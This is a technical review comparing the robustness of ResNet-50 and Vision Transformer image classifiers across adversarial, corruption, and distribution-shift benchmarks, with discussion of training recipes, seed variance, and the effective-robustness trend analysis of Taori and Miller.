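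This error describes how the score would vary with a new set of similar images. Repeating the test on the same images can still give the same score, as it does for Cha and colleagues, who therefore give single numbers for their fixed models. A printed "±" can also refer to other things. Murphy and colleagues give 95% intervals of about half a point for individual corruptions. A single sample of 512 images would imply 4.3 points, so their intervals probably describe an average over many samples.

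Two models tested on the same images should be compared with a paired test, because only images that one model gets right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If two models are both 76% accurate on 50,000 images, and each is right on 2,500 that the other misses, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{5{,}000}/50{,}000$, or 0.14 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.27 points. Cha and colleagues use McNemar's test, which also relies on these disagreements, for their ImageNet-A results.

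### Variation between training runs

Sampling error is calculated for a fixed model. Retraining with a new random seed produces a different model because it changes the starting weights, the order of the images and the random augmentation.

The random seed has little effect on accuracy on clean images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds, and their accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a similar spread, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the gap between the best and worst of Picard's 50 runs as 0.5 points. Picard argues that his experiment underestimates the variation because every run started from the same pretrained network. The 2026 paper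 also cites a study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on another.

Variation can be larger on shifted images because training does not directly control accuracy on them. Training optimizes for correct answers on ordinary photographs, and many different networks can do equally well at this. One network may rely slightly more on fine texture and another on outlines, which hardly affects clean accuracy but can matter once noise or a change of medium destroys one of the cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges* calls such a training procedure underspecified, and concludes that performance under distribution shift remains substantially ambiguous even when clean accuracy is fixed.

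On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored about 13 standard errors above the two used to filter the photographs, though the filter exaggerates this difference. Other examples show less variation between runs. One modified ResNet in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* varied by 0.1 points between runs on clean images and by up to 0.6 on the robustness tests. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points over three seeds on part of ImageNet-R, for models trained on other images from that set.

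Three seeds are too few to measure small differences reliably. In that 2026 experiment, one variant scored 0.10 points higher than another, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. A half-point difference between two single checkpoints can therefore be real for those checkpoints but still be weak evidence about their architectures or training recipes.

### What a report needs to state

For others to compare their numbers, researchers need to state at least:

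- the exact checkpoint, with its source, training data and recipe, and whether its weights stay fixed during the test;
- the resizing method, crop, input resolution and normalisation constants;
- for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, whether the model chooses among 200 classes or 1,000;
- for ImageNet-C, the source of the images, the severities, and whether the score is mCE (with the AlexNet errors used) or plain accuracy;
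- for FGSM, epsilon on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, whether the attack is targeted, and whether the score counts images that the model misclassified before the attack;
- the number of images, the number of training runs, and what any "±" measures.

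## ResNet-50 and ViT compared on all five tests

A ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K beats the standard ResNet-50 on all five tests, but much of that lead comes from differences in training. How much remains depends on the test and on whether the comparison matches the models' training recipe, pretraining data, size or clean accuracy.

### Both models under one protocol

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, scored more than 30 models on clean images and all five tests. For this comparison, they trained their own networks on ImageNet-1K alone. Their FGSM and PGD attacks use an epsilon of 1, presumably one grey level, and PGD takes five steps. The table has no plain ViT, so this section uses DeiT instead.

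| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50* | 25.6 | 79.0 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 65.5 | 5.9 | 42.5 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 25.6 | 75.8 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 53.6 | 3.9 | 46.7 | 32.6 |
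| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.3 | 83.0 | 44.6 | 18.5 | 71.1 | 26.3 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 29.4 |
| DeiT-B | 86.6 | 82.0 | 46.4 | 21.3 | 48.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 32.4 |

DeiT-S beats the standard ResNet-50 on all five tests, but the two differ in more than architecture. DeiT-S trained for longer, with a different optimiser and much heavier augmentation, and it is 3.8 points more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A because the dataset was filtered to exclude images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Mao and colleagues also warn that RandAugment, which applies random distortions during DeiT's training, overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

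The ResNet-50* row shows more clearly what architecture contributes. Mao and colleagues do not explain the asterisk, but the model's clean accuracy of 79.0% suggests a newer training recipe. Against this checkpoint, DeiT-S's lead shrinks from 28.5 to 4.4 points under FGSM, from 15.8 to 4.2 points under PGD, from 22.1 to 10.9 points of mCE on ImageNet-C, and from 18.9 to 13.0 points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, this ResNet-50 is slightly ahead.

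Augmentation can also close the gap on ImageNet-C. The row labelled DeepAugment is probably the checkpoint trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, because its mCE of 53.6 matches the one Hendrycks and colleagues reported for that combination. This model beats DeiT-S by one point of mCE, 4.5 points on ImageNet-R and 3.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, but trails it by 15 points on ImageNet-A.

The original ResNet-50 weights are fixed, so that model's row is still current. Newer figures for ViTs vary with the checkpoint. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B that Elisha and colleagues used in 2026 has a clean accuracy of 81.5%, nearly the same as DeiT-B's. It scores lower than DeiT-B on ImageNet-A (16.1%) and ImageNet-R (33.8%), but higher on ImageNet-Sketch (35.5%).

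### The pretraining confound

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) concluded that ViTs are significantly more robust than convolutional networks. It compared ViTs with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets with group normalisation, and with ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50. The main ViT and BiT checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while ResNet50V2 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. A gap between ViT and ResNet50V2 could therefore come from the architecture, the extra training images or the ViT's larger size.

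Their own results allow a rough separation:

| Model | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.6 | 2.1 | 25.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 with Selective Kernels | None | 27.5 | 6.1 | 28.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 with Global Context blocks | None | 13.7 | 7.4 | 32.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | None | 22 | 6.4 | 26.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 86.9 | 8.6 | 28.2 |
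| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 86.9 | 21.7 | 41.8 |

Pretraining adds about 13 points to ViT-B/16's score on each test. Without pretraining, ViT-S/16 leads ResNet-50 by only 0.9 points on ImageNet-R and by 4.3 on ImageNet-A, where the way images were filtered puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. The EfficientNetV2 model, a smaller convolutional network with an added attention module, beats ViT-S/16 on both. Paul and Chen acknowledge that these models had different training recipes, so we can't use the table to rank the architectures either.

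Comparing ViT with BiT is fairer because both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ViT-L/16 has an mCE of 45.45, compared with 58.27 for a triple-width, 101-layer BiT model, which has more parameters (388 million against 305 million). At severity 5, ViT-L/16 is more accurate on all 15 corruptions, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on contrast to 22 points on elastic distortion.

The advantage is less consistent for the smaller ViT, ViT-B/16. At severity 5, it does worse on all three kinds of noise than the 50-layer BiT, which has less than a third as many parameters. Paul and Chen, however, name contrast as the only corruption on which ViTs do worse.

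Paul and Chen highlight that ViT-L/16 reaches 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times that of a BiT they call comparable. Their appendix implies accuracies of about 6.4% for the 101-layer BiT of normal width and 10.4% for the triple-width version. The factor of 4.3 fits the normal-width model, which has 45 million parameters and is not comparable to ViT-L/16 in size. ViT-L/16's accuracy is 2.7 times that of the triple-width model.

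Even that may be too high. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report 25.0% on ImageNet-A for a triple-width, 101-layer ResNet with the same pretraining. ViT-L/16's lead is 18 points in one paper and 3 in the other. The two papers' scores for ViT-L/16 differ by only 0.02 points, so the disagreement must come from the ResNet checkpoints or from how each team ran them, perhaps at different image sizes.

### Size and pretraining data

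Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs and ResNets of several sizes, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on JFT-300M or not at all. They tested most of the models on 384-pixel images. They concluded that ViTs with enough pretraining are at least as robust as ResNets and gain more from added parameters.

The table below rearranges their scores to pair ViTs with ResNets of similar clean accuracy. Each cell lists the ViT's accuracy first and the ResNet's second. The ImageNet-C scores are averages over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development.

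| Pretraining | ViT and ResNet | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 77.9 / 78.0 | 52.2 / 50.2 | 21.9 / 23.0 | 7.0 / 6.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3 | 84.0 / 84.1 | 65.8 / 59.9 | 38.0 / 34.0 | 26.7 / 20.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16 and ResNet-152x4 | 85.1 / 84.8 | 70.0 / 65.3 | 40.6 / 39.7 | 28.1 / 30.0 |
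| JFT-300M | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3 | 84.1 / 84.9 | 67.7 / 64.2 | 53.0 / 55.4 | 25.5 / 31.2 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 and ResNet-152x4 | 87.1 / 87.3 | 76.1 / 73.4 | 65.3 / 68.5 | 44.0 / 51.2 |

The ViT leads on ImageNet-C in every pair, by 2 to 6 points. On the other two tests, the result depends on the pretraining. After JFT-300M pretraining, the ResNets lead on both, even though ImageNet-A's filter should favour the ViTs.

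The ViT does better when the models are matched by size instead. ViT-L/16 has 307 million parameters, and the closest ResNet in size, ResNet-101x3, has 401 million. After JFT-300M pretraining, ViT-L/16 beats ResNet-101x3 by 6.9 points on ImageNet-C, 2.6 on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152x4, which matches ViT-L/16's clean accuracy, has 965 million parameters. Someone with a limit on parameters would therefore choose the ViT, but that doesn't mean the ViT loses less accuracy on unusual images than an equally accurate ResNet.

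Bhojanapalli and colleagues also say that ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K are less robust than ResNets of similar size. This claim fits the large ViTs better than it fits ViT-B/16, which scores 52.2% on ImageNet-C, higher than even ResNet-50x3 at 51.1%. ViT-L/16 is less accurate than ViT-B/16 on clean images and on all three of these tests, so its extra parameters lower accuracy without more data or a better training recipe.

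ImageNet-R scores from different papers are hard to combine. Mao and colleagues list DeiT-S at 42.2%, while *Transformed CNNs* (2021), a paper on adding self-attention to trained ResNets, lists it at 31.0%. Both report 79.9% for DeiT-S on clean images and 18.9% on ImageNet-A, so they probably tested the same checkpoint. One paper may have scored ImageNet-R over only its 200 classes and the other over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' low scores on ImageNet-R may have the same cause.

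### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with matched recipes

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of two models of similar size. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs and removed some of DeiT's regularisation to suit the shorter training. On clean images, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

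They then tried to close the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S by training ResNet-50 with the whole DeiT-S recipe, but this made little difference. Next they varied the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and three augmentation methods. The best combination for ResNet-50 was stochastic gradient descent with a smoothly falling learning rate, RandAugment and Mixup. They also repeated the comparison with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe.

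| Training | Model | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C error (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, standard recipe | ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 |
| 100 epochs, DeiT-S's recipe | ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 |
| 100 epochs, best mixture | ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 |
| 100 epochs, DeiT-S's recipe | DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 |
| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe | ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 |
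| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe | ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 |
| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe | DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 |
| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe | ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 40.8 |
| 300 epochs, DeiT's recipe | DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.9 | 38.0 |

Bai and colleagues label the last column mCE, but its values look like plain mean errors. Dividing DeiT-S's 42.8 by AlexNet's mean error of about 79% gives roughly 54, close to the mCE of 54.6 that Mao and colleagues report. In 2026, Cha and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 56.4% for DeiT-S, or an error of 43.6%, which is also close to Bai and colleagues' 42.8. Reading Bai and colleagues' figures as ordinary mCEs would make both models seem far more robust than they are.

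After 100 epochs, the better recipe cuts DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 from 9.0 to 5.9 points on ImageNet-A and from 9.9 to 4.3 on ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues chose that recipe partly by its scores on these same tests, which should favor ResNet-50. DeiT-S still did better, which is good evidence that some of its lead comes from the architecture. How much is less certain, because they tried only a few settings, while DeiT's recipe had already been carefully tuned for transformers.

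With 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S again clearly leads ResNet-50, but it is also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues consider that comparison unfair and prefer ResNet-101. DeiT-S leads ResNet-101 by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 3.0 on ImageNet-C. Those leads are modest for a claim that transformers are "much more robust", although ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S.

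Bai and colleagues also tested whether a ResNet-50 could learn robustness from a DeiT-S by distillation. The ResNet-50 student scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with its teacher's 12.2%. When they reversed the roles, the DeiT-S student scored 10.9% and the ResNet-50 teacher 4.5%. Robustness therefore depended much more on the student's architecture than on the teacher's.

Without adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 classified 17.8% at an epsilon of 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level. Both models scored zero at an epsilon of 4/255. After adversarial training at 4/255, DeiT-S scored 35.5% and ResNet-50 scored 26.4%.

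Changing ResNet-50's activation function removed that gap. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. Transformers usually use GELU, a similar function without the corner. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. The smoother function gives adversarial training more useful gradients, so the transformer's advantage came from its activation function, not from self-attention.

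### One recipe for many architectures

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 49 existing architectures with matched settings, such as the same data augmentation, and evaluated more than 1,200 others produced by an automated search. Among models of comparable size, they found that convolutional networks were more robust to natural changes, including those in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, while transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks.

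The five most robust models on ImageNet-C were all convolutional, with ResNeXt-101 first. The five most robust under AutoAttack were all transformers, with ViTAE-S first and ViT-B/32 second. The top models on ImageNet-A were mixed, with the transformer Swin-B first, the convolutional ResNeXt-101 second and the transformer Swin-S third. The general statement that convolutional models are more robust to natural changes therefore fits ImageNet-C better than ImageNet-A. Neither ResNet-50 nor DeiT-S made any of these lists, and the benchmark does not include ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

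The two studies' adversarial results conflict less than they appear to. Bai and colleagues also found DeiT-S more robust than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack before adversarial training. They called the two model families equally robust only after training both adversarially and replacing ResNet-50's activation function.

The disagreement on ImageNet-C probably comes from how each study defines "matched training". Tang and colleagues used common settings for all architectures, but the same settings can suit one family better than another. In their ranking by clean accuracy, four of the top five models are convolutional, and ResNet-152 is ahead of DeiT-B. Under DeiT's own recipe, DeiT-B nearly matches the deeper ResNet-200. The common settings may therefore have suited the transformers less well, which would also have lowered their ImageNet-C scores.

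Transformers are especially sensitive to the choice of training recipe. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with a typical ResNet recipe, its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD by 8.4. Using the same recipe for both models shows the effect of changing only the architecture. To compare the models at their most robust, each needs a recipe that suits it. Both comparisons are valid, but they can favor different models.

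ResNet-50 is also an old convolutional network. In 2022, Pinto and colleagues compared newer ones, such as ConvNeXt, with newer transformers and found no clear winner. Their result is about the two families rather than ResNet-50 itself, so it is compatible with DeiT-S beating ResNet-50. ConvNeXt uses many design choices from transformers, so the next step is to find out which of those choices matter.

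### Which parts of the architecture matter

Bai and colleagues credited "self-attention-like architectures", but DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* added some of DeiT-S's other features to ResNets without adding self-attention. Its ResNets use depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, so large filters need less computation. All the models below were trained with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and needed about as much computation as DeiT-S.

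| Model | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C error (%, lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet with redesigned blocks | 79.7 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| Redesigned, with 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| Redesigned, with patches and 11 by 11 filters | 78.0 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 31.2 |
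| Redesigned, with fewer normalisation and activation layers | 80.5 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Redesigned, with all three changes | 79.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

The redesigned ResNet beats DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch even before the three changes, and on ImageNet-C too with all three. Three other block designs gave similar results, beating DeiT-S by 0.5 to 1.2 points on ImageNet-C and by about 4 points on each of the other two tests. Scores in this paper varied by up to 0.6 points between training runs, so some of the leads on ImageNet-C are within that variation. The best positions for the remaining layers were also chosen using these same tests, which biases the final scores somewhat upward.

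Self-attention is therefore not necessary for DeiT-S's level of robustness on these three tests. It may be necessary on ImageNet-A, where the four modified ResNets scored between 11.8% and 14.0% at normal image size, while other papers report about 19% for DeiT-S. ImageNet-A's filter could account for part of the gap, since the modified networks are still related to ResNet-50.

#### The patch stem

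Replacing the redesigned ResNet's stem (its first stage) with 16-pixel patches, as in a ViT, cut its ImageNet-C error by 4.0 points but also lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Patches of 4 pixels did not help, and they slightly raised ImageNet-C error in three of the four designs.

However, cutting the image into patches does not always seem to help. When Mao and colleagues replaced the patches in DeiT-Ti, a very small DeiT, with a few convolutions, its mCE improved from 71.1 to 69.2.

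The resolution of the grid on which a network does most of its computation may explain both results. The modified ResNet uses 16-pixel patches, so it starts on a 14 by 14 grid and skips the finer 56 by 56 and 28 by 28 grids. When Mao and colleagues moved four of DeiT-Ti's twelve layers to those finer grids, its clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, but its mCE worsened from 71.1 to 76.8. Moving two layers to a coarser grid improved the mCE to 66.9. Fine grids may preserve more of the local detail that noise and blur destroy. Neither paper tested this explanation directly. It would apply mainly to corruption, because one variant with both fine and coarse grids did well on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

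#### Long-range connections

Several experiments suggest that the long-range connections of self-attention improve robustness. When Mao and colleagues restricted DeiT-Ti's attention to small windows, its mCE rose from 71.1 to 76.9 and its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 32.6% to 28.7%. Clean accuracy also fell by 3.1 points, so some of the robustness loss came from the model being worse overall.

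*Transformed CNNs* added self-attention to trained ResNets. A converted 101-layer network matched or beat an unconverted 200-layer one on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, despite lower clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues' hybrid of a ResNet and a DeiT gained less. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A but trailed DeiT-S.

Larger convolution filters also let a network combine distant parts of an image. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, robustness generally rose with filter size and then levelled off. But the benefit was uneven in networks that already had 16-pixel patches. In the table above, larger filters raised the ImageNet-R score by 2.5 points and lowered the ImageNet-Sketch score by 0.8. In another of the four designs, they lowered both scores.

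Mao and colleagues suggest that long-range connections help ViTs learn shapes, which would make them more robust. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, their ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet-1K identified the shape 40.3% of the time, compared with 23.9% for ResNet-50x1, but it scored 1.2 points lower than that ResNet on ImageNet-R.

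Local connections also help. When Mao and colleagues added a convolution to the MLP in each of DeiT-Ti's layers, mCE fell from 71.1 to 65.0 and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 32.6% to 39.0%. None of their other single changes improved either score as much. Combining local and long-range processing may therefore work better than using either alone.

#### Fewer normalisation and activation layers

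A ResNet block normally has a normalisation layer and an activation function after each of its three convolutions. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* kept only one of each per block, because transformers have fewer of them. In the redesigned ResNet, this raised accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and 2.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch, and cut the error on ImageNet-C by 2.9 points. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.7% to 80.5%.

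The remaining activation function worked best after the convolution that increases the number of channels. In the same network, keeping it after the first convolution instead lowered clean accuracy to 67.8% and raised the ImageNet-C error to 65.0%. The paper found the good positions by trial and doesn't establish why they work.

#### The class token

Some model changes improve accuracy under attack but have little effect on other tests. When Mao and colleagues removed DeiT-Ti's class token and averaged the patch vectors instead, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 28.4% under FGSM and from 6.2% to 12.0% under PGD, while scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch moved by no more than 0.1 points. A more elaborate way of forming patches raised accuracy under FGSM but lowered it under PGD, and a similar reversal appears when ViTs are compared with ResNets. An explanation for one test may therefore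 not apply to the others.

### Augmentation and other training methods

Bai and colleagues found that augmentation can help much more on one test than on another. Adding RandAugment and Mixup to ResNet-50 cut its ImageNet-C error by 4.6 points. RandAugment and CutMix cut it by only 0.6 points, but they raised accuracy from 19.7% to 52.4% against an attack that pastes textured patches over the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% against the same attack, and its 28-point lead over the original ResNet-50 came from training on images with pasted rectangles.

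ViTs can also gain from better training. Pyramid Adversarial Training, a 2022 method, adversarially alters training images at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks. It brought a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1K to an mCE of 41.42, compared with 48.5 for DeiT-B. Ordinary adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-C, but Tang and colleagues report that it improved transformers' robustness to every type of change they tested. This difference makes it hard to design a training recipe that favors neither architecture.

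Another candidate is sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It has been used to train later ViTs, to compensate for their weaker built-in assumptions about images. Paul and Chen mention it but do not test its effect on robustness. Bai and colleagues did not include it in their search either, so their best ResNet-50 and DeiT-S may not be the best possible.

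### Object detection and segmentation

Many systems adapt an ImageNet classifier to another task, such as locating objects (detection) or labelling every pixel (segmentation). Yamada and Otani (2022) examined whether the classifier's robustness carries over to the new task. In detection and segmentation, an ordinary Swin Transformer retained its robustness better than convolutional networks whose training had made them robust to ImageNet-C.

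This suggests that architecture is a better source of lasting robustness than special training. It is weaker evidence about ResNet-50 and ViT, because Swin differs from a plain ViT in ways that affect robustness. Mao and colleagues found that Swin-T is more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images (81.2% against 79.9%) but has a worse mCE (62.0 against 54.6). A plain ViT could therefore do better or worse than Swin after the same transfer.

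## How clean accuracy relates to accuracy on the harder tests

Among models trained only on ImageNet, those with higher clean accuracy usually also do better on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The relation bends sharply on ImageNet-A, and clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under FGSM. Where a trend exists, a model is unusually robust to the shift only if its accuracy on the shifted test is well above what the trend predicts from its clean accuracy.

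### Fitting the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues fitted such trends in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models in 213 conditions. For each shifted test set, they plotted each model's accuracy on that set against its clean accuracy, then fitted a line to the 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet-1K without any method aimed at robustness. If a shifted set covered only some of the 1,000 classes, they computed clean accuracy on the same classes.

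Before fitting the line they transformed both accuracies with the logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can't fit across the whole range. The logit stretches both ends of the scale. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, which makes sense because it halves the errors.

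In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues used the probit instead of the logit. The probit is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, and its curve has nearly the same shape as the logit's. They also compared both transformations with ordinary axes on ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the original procedure. The line's $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that it explains, was 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.00 with either transformation.

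### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the clean accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a clean accuracy of $x$. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the distance above the trend:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

They also define relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that uses some robustness method with the same model $f$ without it:

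$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

As an invented example, suppose the fitted trend is $\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = 1.2\,\text{logit}(x) - 1.6$, where $x$ is clean accuracy and $\beta(x)$ is the predicted shifted accuracy. A clean accuracy of 70% has a logit of 0.847, so the predicted logit is −0.583, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 35.8%.

| Invented model | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Trend's prediction (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
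|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 0.0 | – |
| With method A | 70.0 | 42.0 | 35.8 | +6.2 | −2.6 |
| With method B | 80.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 | +7.0 |

Method A beats the trend but lowers accuracy on both test sets, while Method B raises accuracy on both without beating the trend. Someone choosing a model to use would pick B, but a researcher looking for a source of robustness other than higher clean accuracy would study A. Taori and colleagues want a robustness method to beat the trend and also raise accuracy on the harder test set, and few of the models they tested did both.

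Real models behave like method A too. ImageNet-Vid-Robust tests models on short runs of video frames, and a model gets credit for a run only if it classifies every frame correctly. On this test, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Effective robustness also depends on which models count as standard. Including DeiT, whose usual training recipe has heavy augmentation, could shift the fitted line and with it every other model's score. Values from different fits are therefore not directly comparable.

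### How closely models follow the trend

Miller and colleagues extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, most of them on other datasets such as CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes). The table combines their results with three from Taori and colleagues on ObjectNet and the two sets of video frames.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
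| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
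| Tumour slides from three hospitals | Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

$R^2$ can be high even when the shift lowers accuracy substantially. Every standard model does worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, but the drop is so regular that clean accuracy predicts it almost exactly.

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues changed the model size, optimiser settings, training time and number of training images. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. Taori and colleagues found the same for ImageNet. Training on as little as 1/32 of the images, or on fewer classes, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Collecting more photographs of the same kind should therefore raise both accuracies, at least within the range they tested.

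### Why the points can fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an image is a point in $d$ dimensions, made of a class average $y\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its clean accuracy satisfies

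$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. (Here $\beta$ is a fixed number and not the trend function above.) Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

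The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term scatters the classifiers around that line. If $\Delta$ is unrelated to $\theta$, the fraction in the second term is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the fraction is about 1/388 and the classifiers lie very close to the line.

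Under three changes to the model, the accuracies no longer fall on a line. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to point in the opposite direction, which makes the last fraction −1, nearly 400 times its usual size. Pretraining on images that resemble the shifted ones can make $\theta$ depend on $\Delta$. And if the images vary much more in some directions than in others, adding the same amount of noise in every direction changes classifiers' accuracies by different amounts. Real networks aren't linear and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the model only shows how a line could arise. But it suggests that FGSM, web pretraining and Gaussian noise are likely exceptions, and experiments have found all three.

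### The trend on each of the five tests

#### ImageNet-C

The strength of the trend depends on the corruption. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 for eight corruptions: fog, frost, snow, brightness, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. Gaussian noise had one of the weakest fits. Miller and colleagues tested their explanation for this by replacing the usual noise with noise that varies in the same directions as the images, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They could not explain why many corruptions followed a straighter trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10.

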